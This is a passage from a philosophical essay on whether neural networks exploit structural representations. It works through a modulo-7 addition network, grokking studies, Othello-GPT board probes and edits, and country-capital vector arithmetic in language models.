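Once we have a standard of success, we can make a match worse and see whether the system does worse, as in Artiga's test. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that how well a system succeeds depends causally on how similar its internal model is to the target.

The argument relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Here X is how closely the structure of the vehicles matches the structure of the target, and Y is how well the system does its job, such as how often a rat finds food. Structural similarity causes success if raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers Y.

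Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and distorting the links between its place cells by a known amount. If the rat uses the match between these links and the maze, it should find food less often, and its performance should fall in proportion to the distortion. They limit this causal relation to a certain range of similarity, because a very detailed map takes longer to use and a model that fits every past observation may predict new ones badly.

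*Neural Representations Unobserved* gives two examples of how to make a match worse. One dot on a map might stand for both Paris and Rome, or the map might show Rome north of Paris. Artiga's test requires the second kind of fault, because each dot can still stand for one city.

### Comparing rival matches

If the rat gets lost after the distortion, its success depended on some match, but we don't yet know which one. Altering the links between place cells changes how well those links match distances and anything else that varies with distance. Shea proposes choosing the match that would most increase the chance of success if it improved and most reduce it if it weakened.

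This is a rough guide to what a system represents, not a definition. Shea warns that it may give no clear answer, and he applies it only to things that matter for the system's task. It can also pick a less accurate match over a more accurate one. Prey animals often run from noises when no predator is there, so their internal alarm may match noises much better than it matches predators. But on the rare occasions when a predator is there, the match with predators has the most direct effect on whether the animal escapes.

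Shea illustrates the test with an experiment that Constantinescu and colleagues published in 2016. They trained people on pictures of cartoon birds that differed in the length of their legs and necks, so each bird corresponded to a point in a two-dimensional space. The participants had to learn which Christmas symbols went with some of the birds. According to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants in the brain scanner watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for four more seconds, and then chose a symbol.

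Shea considers how people manage to turn one bird into another with as little adjustment as possible. He compares three things that distances between patterns of brain activity might match: distances in the two-dimensional space, differences in leg length alone, and differences in overall image size. A better match with distances in the two-dimensional space would help people most with this task, and a better match with leg length would help somewhat. A better match with image size would make almost no difference and might even do harm.

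Leg length alone isn't enough. Suppose the first bird's legs and neck are both 4 cm long. Two target birds have 7 cm legs, but the first target has a 4 cm neck and the second has an 8 cm neck. In the two-dimensional space, the targets are 3 cm and 5 cm from the first bird. If neural distances matched leg length alone, both targets would seem equally far away, and nothing would indicate that reaching the second target also requires a longer neck.

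Shea's verdict is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about what would happen if the matches changed, and nobody tested this by altering the participants' neural distances. The main neural evidence was also less direct than his description suggests. It was a signal that rose and fell six times as the direction of change went through a full circle. Researchers call this a grid-like code, after cells that fire in a regular grid of places as an animal moves around.

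A later paper, *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, tested whether a similar code helped people apply what they had learned to a rotated version of a task. The code rotated only after the participants had adjusted their behaviour. The rotation may have helped them later, but it can't explain their first successes.

### Whether the vehicle does all the work

An experimenter can change a similarity only by changing one of the two similar things. To make a rat's map of a maze less accurate, for example, we have to change either the map or the maze. It may then seem simpler to say that the map's own structure causes the rat's success, and that its similarity to the maze does not.

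Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses a rat's behavior with its success. Changing the map changes the rat's route, but whether the new route leads to food depends on the maze.

| | In maze 1 | In maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rat with a map of maze 1 | Finds food | Gets lost |
| Rat with a map of maze 2 | Gets lost | Finds food |

Replacing the first map with the second makes the rat less successful in maze 1 and more successful in maze 2. The map's structure therefore has no systematic relation to success, since any relation we find in one maze doesn't hold in another. Success does depend systematically on the similarity between the map and the maze. This relation holds when the maze changes because the degree of similarity already depends on the maze.

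This answers the claim that the map alone explains success. Similarity between the map and the maze covers every combination of the two with one generalisation. A critic could still cite the map and the maze as two separate causes without mentioning similarity, but would then have to state the result for each combination separately.

Shea makes the more modest claim that content is at least relevant to explaining behaviour, and stays neutral on whether it is also a cause. He borrows this distinction from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who discuss why a square peg won't go into a round hole of the same area. The peg's squareness explains this, even if particular bits of wood do the pushing, and Shea thinks content is relevant to behaviour in the same way. Relevance seems to be enough for choosing between rival targets.

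Two structures can match under several mappings, and a system may succeed only if the right one holds. The reply overlooks this because it treats the similarity between a map and a maze as a single quantity. A small network that does arithmetic illustrates the problem.

### Addition on a ring of seven

To add numbers modulo 7, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. For example, 4 + 5 is 9, which leaves 2. Suppose a network receives two tokens from "0" to "6" and outputs the token for their total modulo 7. Its middle layer has seven states, arranged in a ring at positions 0 to 6. When the total is *a*, the layer enters the state at position 3*a* modulo 7.

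| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the ring | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

An observer who sees only the ring might assume that position 1 stands for one, position 2 for two, and so on. This reading preserves addition, but so does multiplying every position by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. For any multiplier *k* and positions *p* and *q*,

*k*(*p* + *q*) = *kp* + *kq* (modulo 7).

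Since 7 is prime, each of these multipliers also gives every position a different number. No other one-to-one reading preserves addition. Position *p* is the sum of *p* copies of position 1, so the number for position 1 determines all the rest. That number can be anything from 1 to 6, but not 0, because then every position would stand for 0.

Six readings therefore fit the geometry, and we can use an intervention to choose among them. We run the network on "1" and "1", which puts it in the state at position 6. Then we run it on "2" and "3", which would normally lead to position 1 and the output "5". When we replace the state in this second run with the one from the first, the network outputs "2".

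| Multiply the position by | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What position 6 stands for | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only multiplication by 5 predicts the result, because 5 × 6 is 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. It also gives the right number for every other position, since 5 × 3*a* is 15*a*, and 15 leaves a remainder of 1.

The network also answers "2" on the first run, without any intervention, but that answer might have reached the output by a route that bypasses the ring. The second run rules this out, because its inputs were "2" and "3", and only the copied state could have led to the answer "2".

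We can also apply Shea's test by inserting a step that moves states to new positions before the later layers read them. The table compares two interpretations across the seven possible totals.

| Where the later layers find each total | Right under × 5 | Right under × 1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its usual position | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| As usual, but with the positions for 1 and 2 swapped | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
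| Total *a* at position *a* | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The number of correct answers follows the match under multiplication by 5. Making the other match perfect ruins the network's performance.

The last row also bears on the claim that similarity causes success. With total *a* at position *a*, the ring still has exactly the structure of addition, yet the network gets six of the seven totals wrong. Success therefore depends on how closely the ring matches addition under one particular mapping, not just any mapping. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's variable X can predict success only if it includes that mapping.

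These results don't show that the network uses any relation between its states, because a later layer with a separate stored answer for each of the seven positions would pass both tests. To find out whether the network adds positions, we would need a task in which it combines states, such as adding a third number to a running total. Suppose we put the network at position 6, which stands for a total of 2, and the third number is 4. A network that adds on the ring should move 12 positions, which is the same as moving 5, and end at position 4. Multiplying that position by 5 modulo 7 converts it to a total of 6, which is the correct sum of 2 and 4. A network with a stored entry for each combination would give the same answer, so researchers would also have to look at how it computes the step.

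### What the later layers distinguish

Suppose we keep the ring but replace the later layers with ones that output only whether the total is zero. All six readings assign 0 to position 0 and some other number to every other position, so they make the same predictions and no intervention on the ring can distinguish them. Interventions exclude more readings when the later layers output more detailed information about the total.

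| What the later layers report | Multipliers that fit every result |
|---|---|
| Whether the total is zero | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Whether the total is 1, 2 or 4 | 3, 5, 6 |
| How far the total is from zero round the ring, in either direction | 2, 5 |
| The exact total | 5 |

A general rule lies behind the table. Let R(*a*) be the report for total *a*. A reading that multiplies positions by *k* gives the state for that total the number 3*ka*. It fits every result if and only if

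R(3*ka*) = R(*a*)

for every total *a*. The readings that survive are those that change the numbers only in ways that make no difference to the report. How determinate the states' contents are thus depends on how much of the structure later processing uses, even though the ring is the same in all four cases.

Several parts of a network can together fix a mapping even if each part alone is compatible with more than one. If one part outputs whether the total is 1, 2 or 4, and another outputs how far it is from zero, only multiplication by 5 fits both. A researcher who studied just one of these parts would find the ring's content less determinate than it is for the whole network.

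### Relabelling the inputs and outputs

We have so far assumed that the token "2" stands for the number two, as it does for people. But the network only receives one of seven possible inputs and produces one of seven possible outputs. Suppose instead that every token *x*, wherever it occurs, stands for 3*x*, so that "2" stands for six.

The inputs "1" and "1" now mean three plus three, which is six. They lead to position 6, and the network outputs "2", which also means six. When we copy the state at position 6 into another run, the network again outputs "2". The intervention seemed to rule out the reading on which position 6 means six, but that reading now fits every result.

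No further intervention would help. Let *i*, *m* and *o* assign numbers to the input tokens, internal states and output tokens. Let S(*x*, *y*) be the state that the network reaches from tokens *x* and *y*, and T(*s*) the token it produces from state *s*, whether it reached that state by itself or an experimenter put it there. The three assignments fit every result if, for all tokens and states,

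*m*(S(*x*, *y*)) = *i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*) and *o*(T(*s*)) = *m*(*s*).

Now take any automorphism *g* of addition modulo 7, such as multiplication by 3. If we apply *g* to both sides of each equation and use the fact that it preserves addition, we get

*g*(*m*(S(*x*, *y*))) = *g*(*i*(*x*)) + *g*(*i*(*y*)) and *g*(*o*(T(*s*))) = *g*(*m*(*s*)).

If the original assignments fit every result, the relabelled ones do too. Because *g* is one-to-one, the converse also holds, so the two sets of assignments fit exactly the same results. Another experiment would only supply another input or state, and the equations already cover all of them.

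If we keep the reading of the output tokens fixed, the second equation requires *m*(*s*) to equal *o*(T(*s*)), which gives each state exactly one number. In this network, interventions therefore determine what the internal states stand for relative to a reading of the inputs and outputs, but they can't determine that reading.

A richer task leaves fewer ways to relabel. If the network also multiplied numbers modulo 7, reading *x* as 3*x* would no longer work, because 1 × 1 = 1 would become 3 × 3 = 3, but 3 × 3 is 2 modulo 7. Only the ordinary reading preserves both addition and multiplication. But this settles only which number goes with which token, assuming that the tokens represent numbers. As Newman's argument would suggest, we could still replace the seven numbers with any seven other things and define "addition" and "multiplication" on them to match.

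### Effects that matter under any label

A theory based on exploitation can appeal to what the outputs do, so it isn't limited to matching labels with labels. Suppose the network controls a robot in a circular corridor with seven rooms. The robot leaves its charger and makes two trips clockwise, and after each trip a sensor sends the network a token for the number of rooms moved. The network then outputs a token, which makes the wheels move the robot anticlockwise by the corresponding number of rooms.

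After two trips of one room each, the network is at position 6, and its output "2" takes the robot back two rooms to the charger. Whether the robot reaches the charger doesn't depend on how anyone reads the token. If position 6 meant that the robot was six rooms away, the state would be false even though it led the robot to the charger, and this reading wouldn't explain why going back two rooms was right.

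The charger, the corridor and the robot's movements fix which distance the state stands for, whatever we call it. Someone could defend the other reading by counting a move of one room as three units, but then "six" would be another name for a distance of two rooms, and the disagreement would be only about notation.

Shea's theory already gives such facts a role through the correlations between states and locations. Where these correlations don't settle what the states represent, he says we should also compare how accurately the states would match the locations under different mappings. In the corridor, the wrong mapping would give the wrong room as the robot's location on every trip that ended away from the charger.

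This response works less well if the network only exchanges symbols with a program that rewards correct answers. Training can establish that "2" is the successful response to "1" and "1". But if we read every token *x* as 3*x*, the complete table of sums contains the same facts as before, so every rewarded answer is still correct. A reward is a real event that doesn't depend on labels, but it can't determine which of two readings is right if both make the same answers correct. To decide between them, we would need something beyond the sums, such as what people do with the answers.

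### Modular addition in trained networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task, using addition modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon learned its training pairs but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

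The network had learned to place the numbers on rings. On a ring with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of

2π*ka* / 113,

which amounts to storing it at position *ka* on a ring with 113 positions. The imaginary network above stores its totals at frequency 3 in the same sense. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding a number then corresponds to a rotation, because increasing *a* by *c* moves it *kc* positions round the ring.

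Nanda and colleagues found that later parts of the network relied on five rings, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same position stands for different numbers on different rings. If we count in the same direction on each, position 1 stands for 105 on the first ring, and for 42, 102, 35 and 50 on the others. Someone who saw only how the positions are arranged on one ring could assign numbers to them in 112 ways that preserve addition.

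The way the network computes its answers picks out one reading for each ring, given the usual labels for the tokens. It gives every possible answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113).

Each term is greatest when *c* is the correct total, because the output weights read each ring at its own frequency. For example, 44 neurons respond mainly to frequency 14, and their connections to the output contain almost only that frequency. If the output weights instead read this ring at frequency 35, its term for 1 + 1 would be greatest at *c* = 46. On a single ring, the correct answer would score 1 and the next-highest answers about 0.998. Adding several rings widens this gap, because different wrong answers score highly on different rings.

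Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. The intact network's loss, a measure of error, was about 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions in its activations that carry the five rings to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Keeping only those directions cut the intact network's loss by half. This is strong evidence that the answers depend on the rings. But the deletions don't distinguish between the 112 readings, because deleting a ring destroys its match with numbers under all of them at once. The evidence for one reading over the others comes from the output weights. A more direct test would be to turn each ring by *k* positions and see whether the answer goes up by one.

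The deletions also show when the network began to use the rings. Early in training, removing the five frequencies from its outputs barely affected its accuracy on the training pairs, because it had memorised them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing them harmed performance more and more, although the intact network's performance hardly changed. Its correct answers on those pairs had come to depend on the rings, a change that could not be seen from the answers alone. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of a developing mechanism.

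The frequencies a network uses seem to depend on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network, with 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possibilities (opposite directions round a ring count as the same frequency). The paper proves, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron and that the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights.

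The network's input and output weights need to agree. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of this general kind can add modulo any odd prime if each neuron uses the same frequency for input and output and its waves have suitably related starting points. Any nonzero frequency works, and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Similarly, multiplying by 3 at the input was harmless in the imaginary network because the later layers multiplied by 5 at the output.

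The relabelling argument applies to these networks too. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, each input token was a list of 113 numbers, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else, so no two tokens were more alike than any other two. If we read every token *x* as standing for 14*x*, position *p* on the ring with frequency 14 stands for the number *p*, and the ring with frequency 35 becomes one with frequency 59. We can make any one ring look this simple by choosing suitable labels, but not all five at once, because relabelling multiplies all their frequencies by the same factor.

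Some of a network's inputs can also be more alike than others. In an experiment from *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network learned to add modulo 20 from inputs made of three waves of different strengths. It learned the strongest wave first, then the others in turn. Such inputs give a physical reason to treat some tokens as neighbours, so relabelling the tokens would change something about the task. But the similarities are between the inputs, and they don't show whether the tokens stand for numbers, rooms or hours on a clock.

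A ring also does not determine how a network adds. Nanda and colleagues' network combined rotations, a method later researchers called the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between two numbers' points on a ring. The method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention. Both methods can give the right total, but they use different relations between the same kind of states.

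How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. On this description, the two methods use the same information in different ways. In one Pizza network that added modulo 59, for example, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responded strongly to numbers about four apart. Such a group only narrows down the answer, and the other groups supply the remaining information.

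## What experiments on networks have shown

The network that added modulo 7 was imaginary, so we could move its states around knowing that nothing else had changed. With a real trained network, researchers first have to find the relevant states, and editing them may disturb other things. They then need to answer two questions that Williams separates. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the internal structure. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its task when that structure more closely matches something outside it. Even if an experiment shows that the answer to both is yes, it may not show which of two targets with nearly the same structure the network represents.

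### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Given the squares played so far, it had to predict the next. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't simply have memorised games, because a copy trained without any games that open at C5, about a quarter of the possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

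Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer of the network. Probes with one extra, non-linear layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, but about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They had to repeat the adjustment over several layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information about the old board. They then counted the errors in the network's top predictions, which were legal moves for the edited board that were missing and illegal moves that were included. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

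This shows causal sensitivity and is also good evidence of success relevance. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so predicting likely moves and predicting legal ones are the same task, and the dispute about Warsaw doesn't arise. When an edit makes the internal board wrong about the actual game, the network's predictions about that game also become wrong, in the way we would expect from the edited board.

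Half of the test cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. After the edits, the network's predictions still followed the rules for these boards, leaving only 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. This counts against the idea that the activations represent only sequences of moves and not the resulting boards.

Another copy learned from games between expert players. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time to see which squares affected each copy's top prediction. For the copy trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for the copy trained on expert games, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

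### Black and white, or mine and theirs

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a unit that Nanda found while looking for the source of these predictions. When Black was about to move, the unit responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and when White was about to move, it responded to the same two squares with the colours reversed. This suggested that the network might encode each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white.

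Suppose a coordinate *x* in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

| Player about to move | Colour of the disc | Whose disc it is | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

On Black's moves alone, +1 could mean either "black" or "mine", and on White's moves alone it could mean either "white" or "mine". The two readings agree at any one move, apart from a swap of the colour names, so no probe or edit at that move can distinguish them, but comparing moves can. A disc that stays black for several turns should keep the same value if *x* stands for colour, but its value changes sign every time the turn passes to the other player.

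This explains why linear probes for colour did so badly. Let *t* be +1 on Black's moves and −1 on White's, and suppose that a linear probe reports "black" whenever

*wx* + *ut* + *c* > 0.

A linear probe has to report "black" when *x* and *t* are both +1 and when both are −1. Adding the inequalities for these two cases gives 2*c* > 0, where *c* is the probe's constant term. The probe also has to report "white" when one is +1 and the other is −1, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives 2*c* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. The colour depends on the product *xt*, which a non-linear probe can compute. Nanda suspects that the original probes did something like this.

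A linear probe that Nanda trained on Black's moves alone was nearly perfect, and it also worked fairly well on White's moves when its answers were reversed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on all moves. The best probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the colours. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%, since roughly half the squares are empty on average.

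They also found a simpler way to edit the board. They added a fixed vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at each layer instead of adjusting the activations step by step.

| Edit to one square | Errors without an edit | Errors after step-by-step adjustment | Errors after adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disc changes sides | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

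Adding the "mine" vector should have the same effect as adding a black disc on Black's move and a white disc on White's. The test positions presumably included both players' turns. If so, the low error rate supports interpreting the vector as "mine" rather than as either colour, because a vector that always meant "black" would have given the wrong result about half the time.

The colour isn't needed to explain how the network succeeds, although *x* and *t* could still be said to represent it jointly. If we swap the colours of all the discs and change whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same, so they depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent. Nanda also found a unit whose input weights suggest that it detects an empty square, an opposing disc and one of the player's own discs along a diagonal. Playing on the empty square is legal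 because it would trap the opposing disc, and the unit can detect this move without any information about colour.

The unit also shows why Othello-GPT isn't a clear case of an exploited *structural* correspondence. It combines the states for three squares, but the fact that those squares lie in a line seems to be built into its weights, so the network doesn't have to use a relation between the states to represent a relation between the squares. Li and colleagues found that the probe weights for neighbouring squares form a rough grid. But probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the grid, and changing what is on one square doesn't test whether the network uses the grid. As with bee dances, the correlation between each state and what it stands for may be enough.

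The internal board may not explain all of the network's success. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the network may use a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the internal board still worked at this stage, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network may use both methods.

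Edits also work better in some layers than in others. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made linear edits at each layer of several Othello networks and concluded that the networks develop and use a representation of the board about halfway through their layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but it does not show that all seven models use those features.

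### Harding's three conditions

Harding's account of representation sets out more exactly what such experiments need to show. Suppose we want to know whether a pattern of activations represents a property Z, such as whose disc is on a square. The account has three conditions:

1. The pattern carries information about Z.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The pattern can misrepresent Z.

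A probe can test the first condition, and an intervention can test the second. One way to test the third is to make the pattern wrong about Z and check whether the system makes the corresponding mistake. The Othello edits do this well, because the edited network predicts the moves that would be legal if the disc had changed sides. Arbitrary damage might just make it play badly.

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third, that misrepresentation must be possible. It argues that this condition isn't needed to diagnose representation, because accurate representation alone doesn't explain success and misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. The paper may be right about what representation is, but the third condition is still useful for choosing a target, because we would often expect different mistakes depending on which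 target is correct.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the property we choose. *Use and usability* (2026) considers the view that information is usable only if a linear decoder can read it. The errors of the best such decoder might then count as misrepresentations. By that standard, Othello-GPT would misrepresent the colours of many discs even when its predictions were perfect. It seems better to conclude that colour was the wrong property to look for.

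Harding's conditions do not by themselves prevent this kind of mistake. If researchers had studied only Black's moves, "black" would have passed all three tests as easily as "mine". Probes for the two properties would have had the same training labels, so researchers could have found the right direction in activation space but been wrong about which property it encodes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the direction and sometimes for the property.

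### Countries and capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They applied a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which word scored highest after each layer. In one example from GPT2-Medium, the top word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. Layer 19's feed-forward block, which processes each word's activation separately, made this change by adding a vector.

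Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of several feed-forward blocks with this vector while the model processed a new text, a repeating string of unrelated words that included "China". Nothing in it indicated that the question was about capitals. Normally the model would have continued the pattern with "China", but with the vector it favoured "Beijing".

They repeated this with other countries and did similar experiments with two other tasks.

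| Task | Right answer came first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Give a word's uppercase form | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Give a verb's past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

In many other cases, the right answer rose in the model's ranking but didn't reach first place. For capitals, it rose on average from about tenth place to third. When the vector had no real effect, the model's top answer usually remained the country's name. Occasionally the model switched to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues think failures were more common for capitals because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, perhaps because texts rarely mention them.

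When the method works, the same vector *v* takes the activation for a country to one that produces its capital. Roughly,

Warsaw − Poland = *v* = Beijing − China,

where each name stands for an activation. The four points then form a parallelogram. If the points for Warsaw and Beijing swapped places, adding *v* to Poland's activation would lead to the wrong city, so the arrangement matters to how the model finds the answer.

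However, the feed-forward block could add a vector it learned during training, without comparing Poland with Warsaw. Williams speculates that a model whose prompt gives France and Paris as an example might compute the difference between their activations and apply it to Poland. This would be a much clearer case of using a relation between states, and attention could help by bringing the two activations together. The experiment does not test this idea because the researchers supplied the vector instead of having the model compute it.

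Of the relations they tested, Merullo and colleagues found the model using this method only for those that pair things one to one. When the prompt already contained the answer, they could remove many feed-forward blocks with little effect, presumably because attention copied it from there. The same arrangement of activations could therefore help explain the model's success at one task but be irrelevant to another.

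*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tests the parallelogram for countries and capitals by calculating where the fourth point should be and finding the nearest word. It does this for single words and for words in sentences such as "She travelled to Greece". Such a test can show how well the geometry fits, but not whether later layers rely on it.

Neither kind of test shows whether the target is capital cities or the way their names occur in text. The failures with rarely mentioned countries don't show which it is either, because a model trained on few mentions of a country may lack both the word association and the fact.

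### Editing a map of the world

The map that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found in Llama-2 raises the same problem. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they probed the model's activations for the locations of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Linear probes recovered both locations and dates, and changing the prompt made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single units that reliably tracked coordinates or dates.

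But probes can't show that a model uses the information they detect. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probes to equipment that reads a word from the ripples its letters make in a pond.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use such a map. They gave two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, the names of cities from 100 countries. Distances between the models' activations for countries matched geographical distances only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 (1 means the two orders agree perfectly). Probes predicted latitude and longitude much more convincingly.

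Chen and colleagues then used the probes to edit the activations. For a city such as Tokyo, they changed the activation so that the probe's estimate moved closer to the city's real position or further from it. They measured how well a separate classifier could identify the country from the last layer, and how well the model completed sentences saying which country the city was in. Moving the estimates further away clearly made the models' answers worse. Moving them closer helped, but much less, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

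The small improvement is more informative than the larger decline because few changes to a network's activations improve its answers, whereas almost any large change can make them worse. The improvement suggests that later layers use something that varies with location.

The experiment doesn't show that later layers use distances between cities. Artiga's test requires the link between a city's activation and its location to stay the same, but each edit changed that link. A later layer could divide the activation space into countries and check which country a city's activation falls in. The edits would affect this layer too, even though it never compares two cities.

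Williams makes two other criticisms. The first is that Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was true, even though both models had only been trained to predict text. Williams would have measured how *probable* the answers were. The two measures will usually agree about which country a city is in, but they could differ for a city that people often put in the wrong country.

The second criticism is that Chen and colleagues may have altered more than the activations' match with real geography. Texts often mention nearby places together, and even word vectors that record only such patterns contain rough coordinates. Making an activation less accurate about a city's location may therefore also make it less accurate about which words appear near the city's name. Either change could have caused the drop in performance.

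### Separating the world from word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a network relies on the real structure or on the statistics of words. Researchers would rearrange the activations at one layer to match the real structure more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely. If the network relies on the real structure, there should be a layer where improving the match to that structure helps more than improving the match to word statistics, and where weakening the match to that structure does more harm.

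This works only if the two structures differ. Williams suggests that they do for countries whose best-known city isn't the capital. Texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, and they may also mention Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, its capital. Moving the activations to pair Australia with Canberra would improve the match with the facts, while pairing it with Sydney would improve the match with the word pairings.

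Which of the two matches a network seems to rely on might depend on whether researchers score its answers by probability or by truth.

The two rearrangements would also have to change the activations by about the same amount, because a bigger change could have a bigger effect whatever it matched. A more fundamental problem is that word statistics include more than which names occur together. They also include which names tend to follow "The capital of Australia is", and texts rarely call Sydney the capital. If the model has learned such patterns, they match the real capitals almost perfectly, so researchers can't improve the match to either the word statistics or the real capitals without improving the match to the other.

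The experiment could therefore show that a model doesn't rely on simple word pairings, but it might not show that the model relies on the capitals themselves. To show that, researchers would need cases where most writers are wrong, as in the imaginary move to Kraków, and those cases would have to affect what the network does. If the network learned only from texts that all made the same mistake, researchers would have no reason to expect its states to match the truth better than they match the texts.

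### Changing the arrangement of activations

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, come closer to changing a structural match and measuring its effect on success. They gave language models a game in which the models had to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every so often, all the correct answers were reversed without warning.

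A model that learns each word's answer separately has to get each word wrong before it adapts, but one that infers from its first mistake that every answer has been reversed can get the other words right immediately. Models did the latter in some sessions, though less often than people did. In those sessions, the difference between activations for the two sets of rules was similar for every word, which is the same kind of parallel arrangement as in the example of countries and capitals.

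Zeng and Wang tested whether the arrangement mattered by adding a constraint that pushed the higher layers towards it. Sessions in which the models made the inference became 2.7 times as common. There was also an effect in the other direction, as training models on sequences from the game made the arrangement about 33% more parallel.

This is good evidence of success relevance, because the game determines which answers are correct, and the models did better when their activations reflected the game's hidden structure more closely. But adding a constraint can change more than the geometry, and those other changes might explain part of the improvement. Williams's comparison would also require pushing the activations towards a rival arrangement, such as one based on how much money each answer earns, to see which arrangement helped more.

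McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a more targeted edit to find out how a model keeps track of which word goes where. If the model's activation for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of one vector per word, it would be the same as its activation for "dogs chase cats".

They tested the hypothesis that networks combine each element, called a filler, with a role that gives its position. If *fᵢ* is a filler's vector and *rᵢ* is the vector for its role, the whole activation is approximately

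E = W(Σᵢ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, turn and shift the result. In a very simple case, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out W and b, the pair CA is then

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1),

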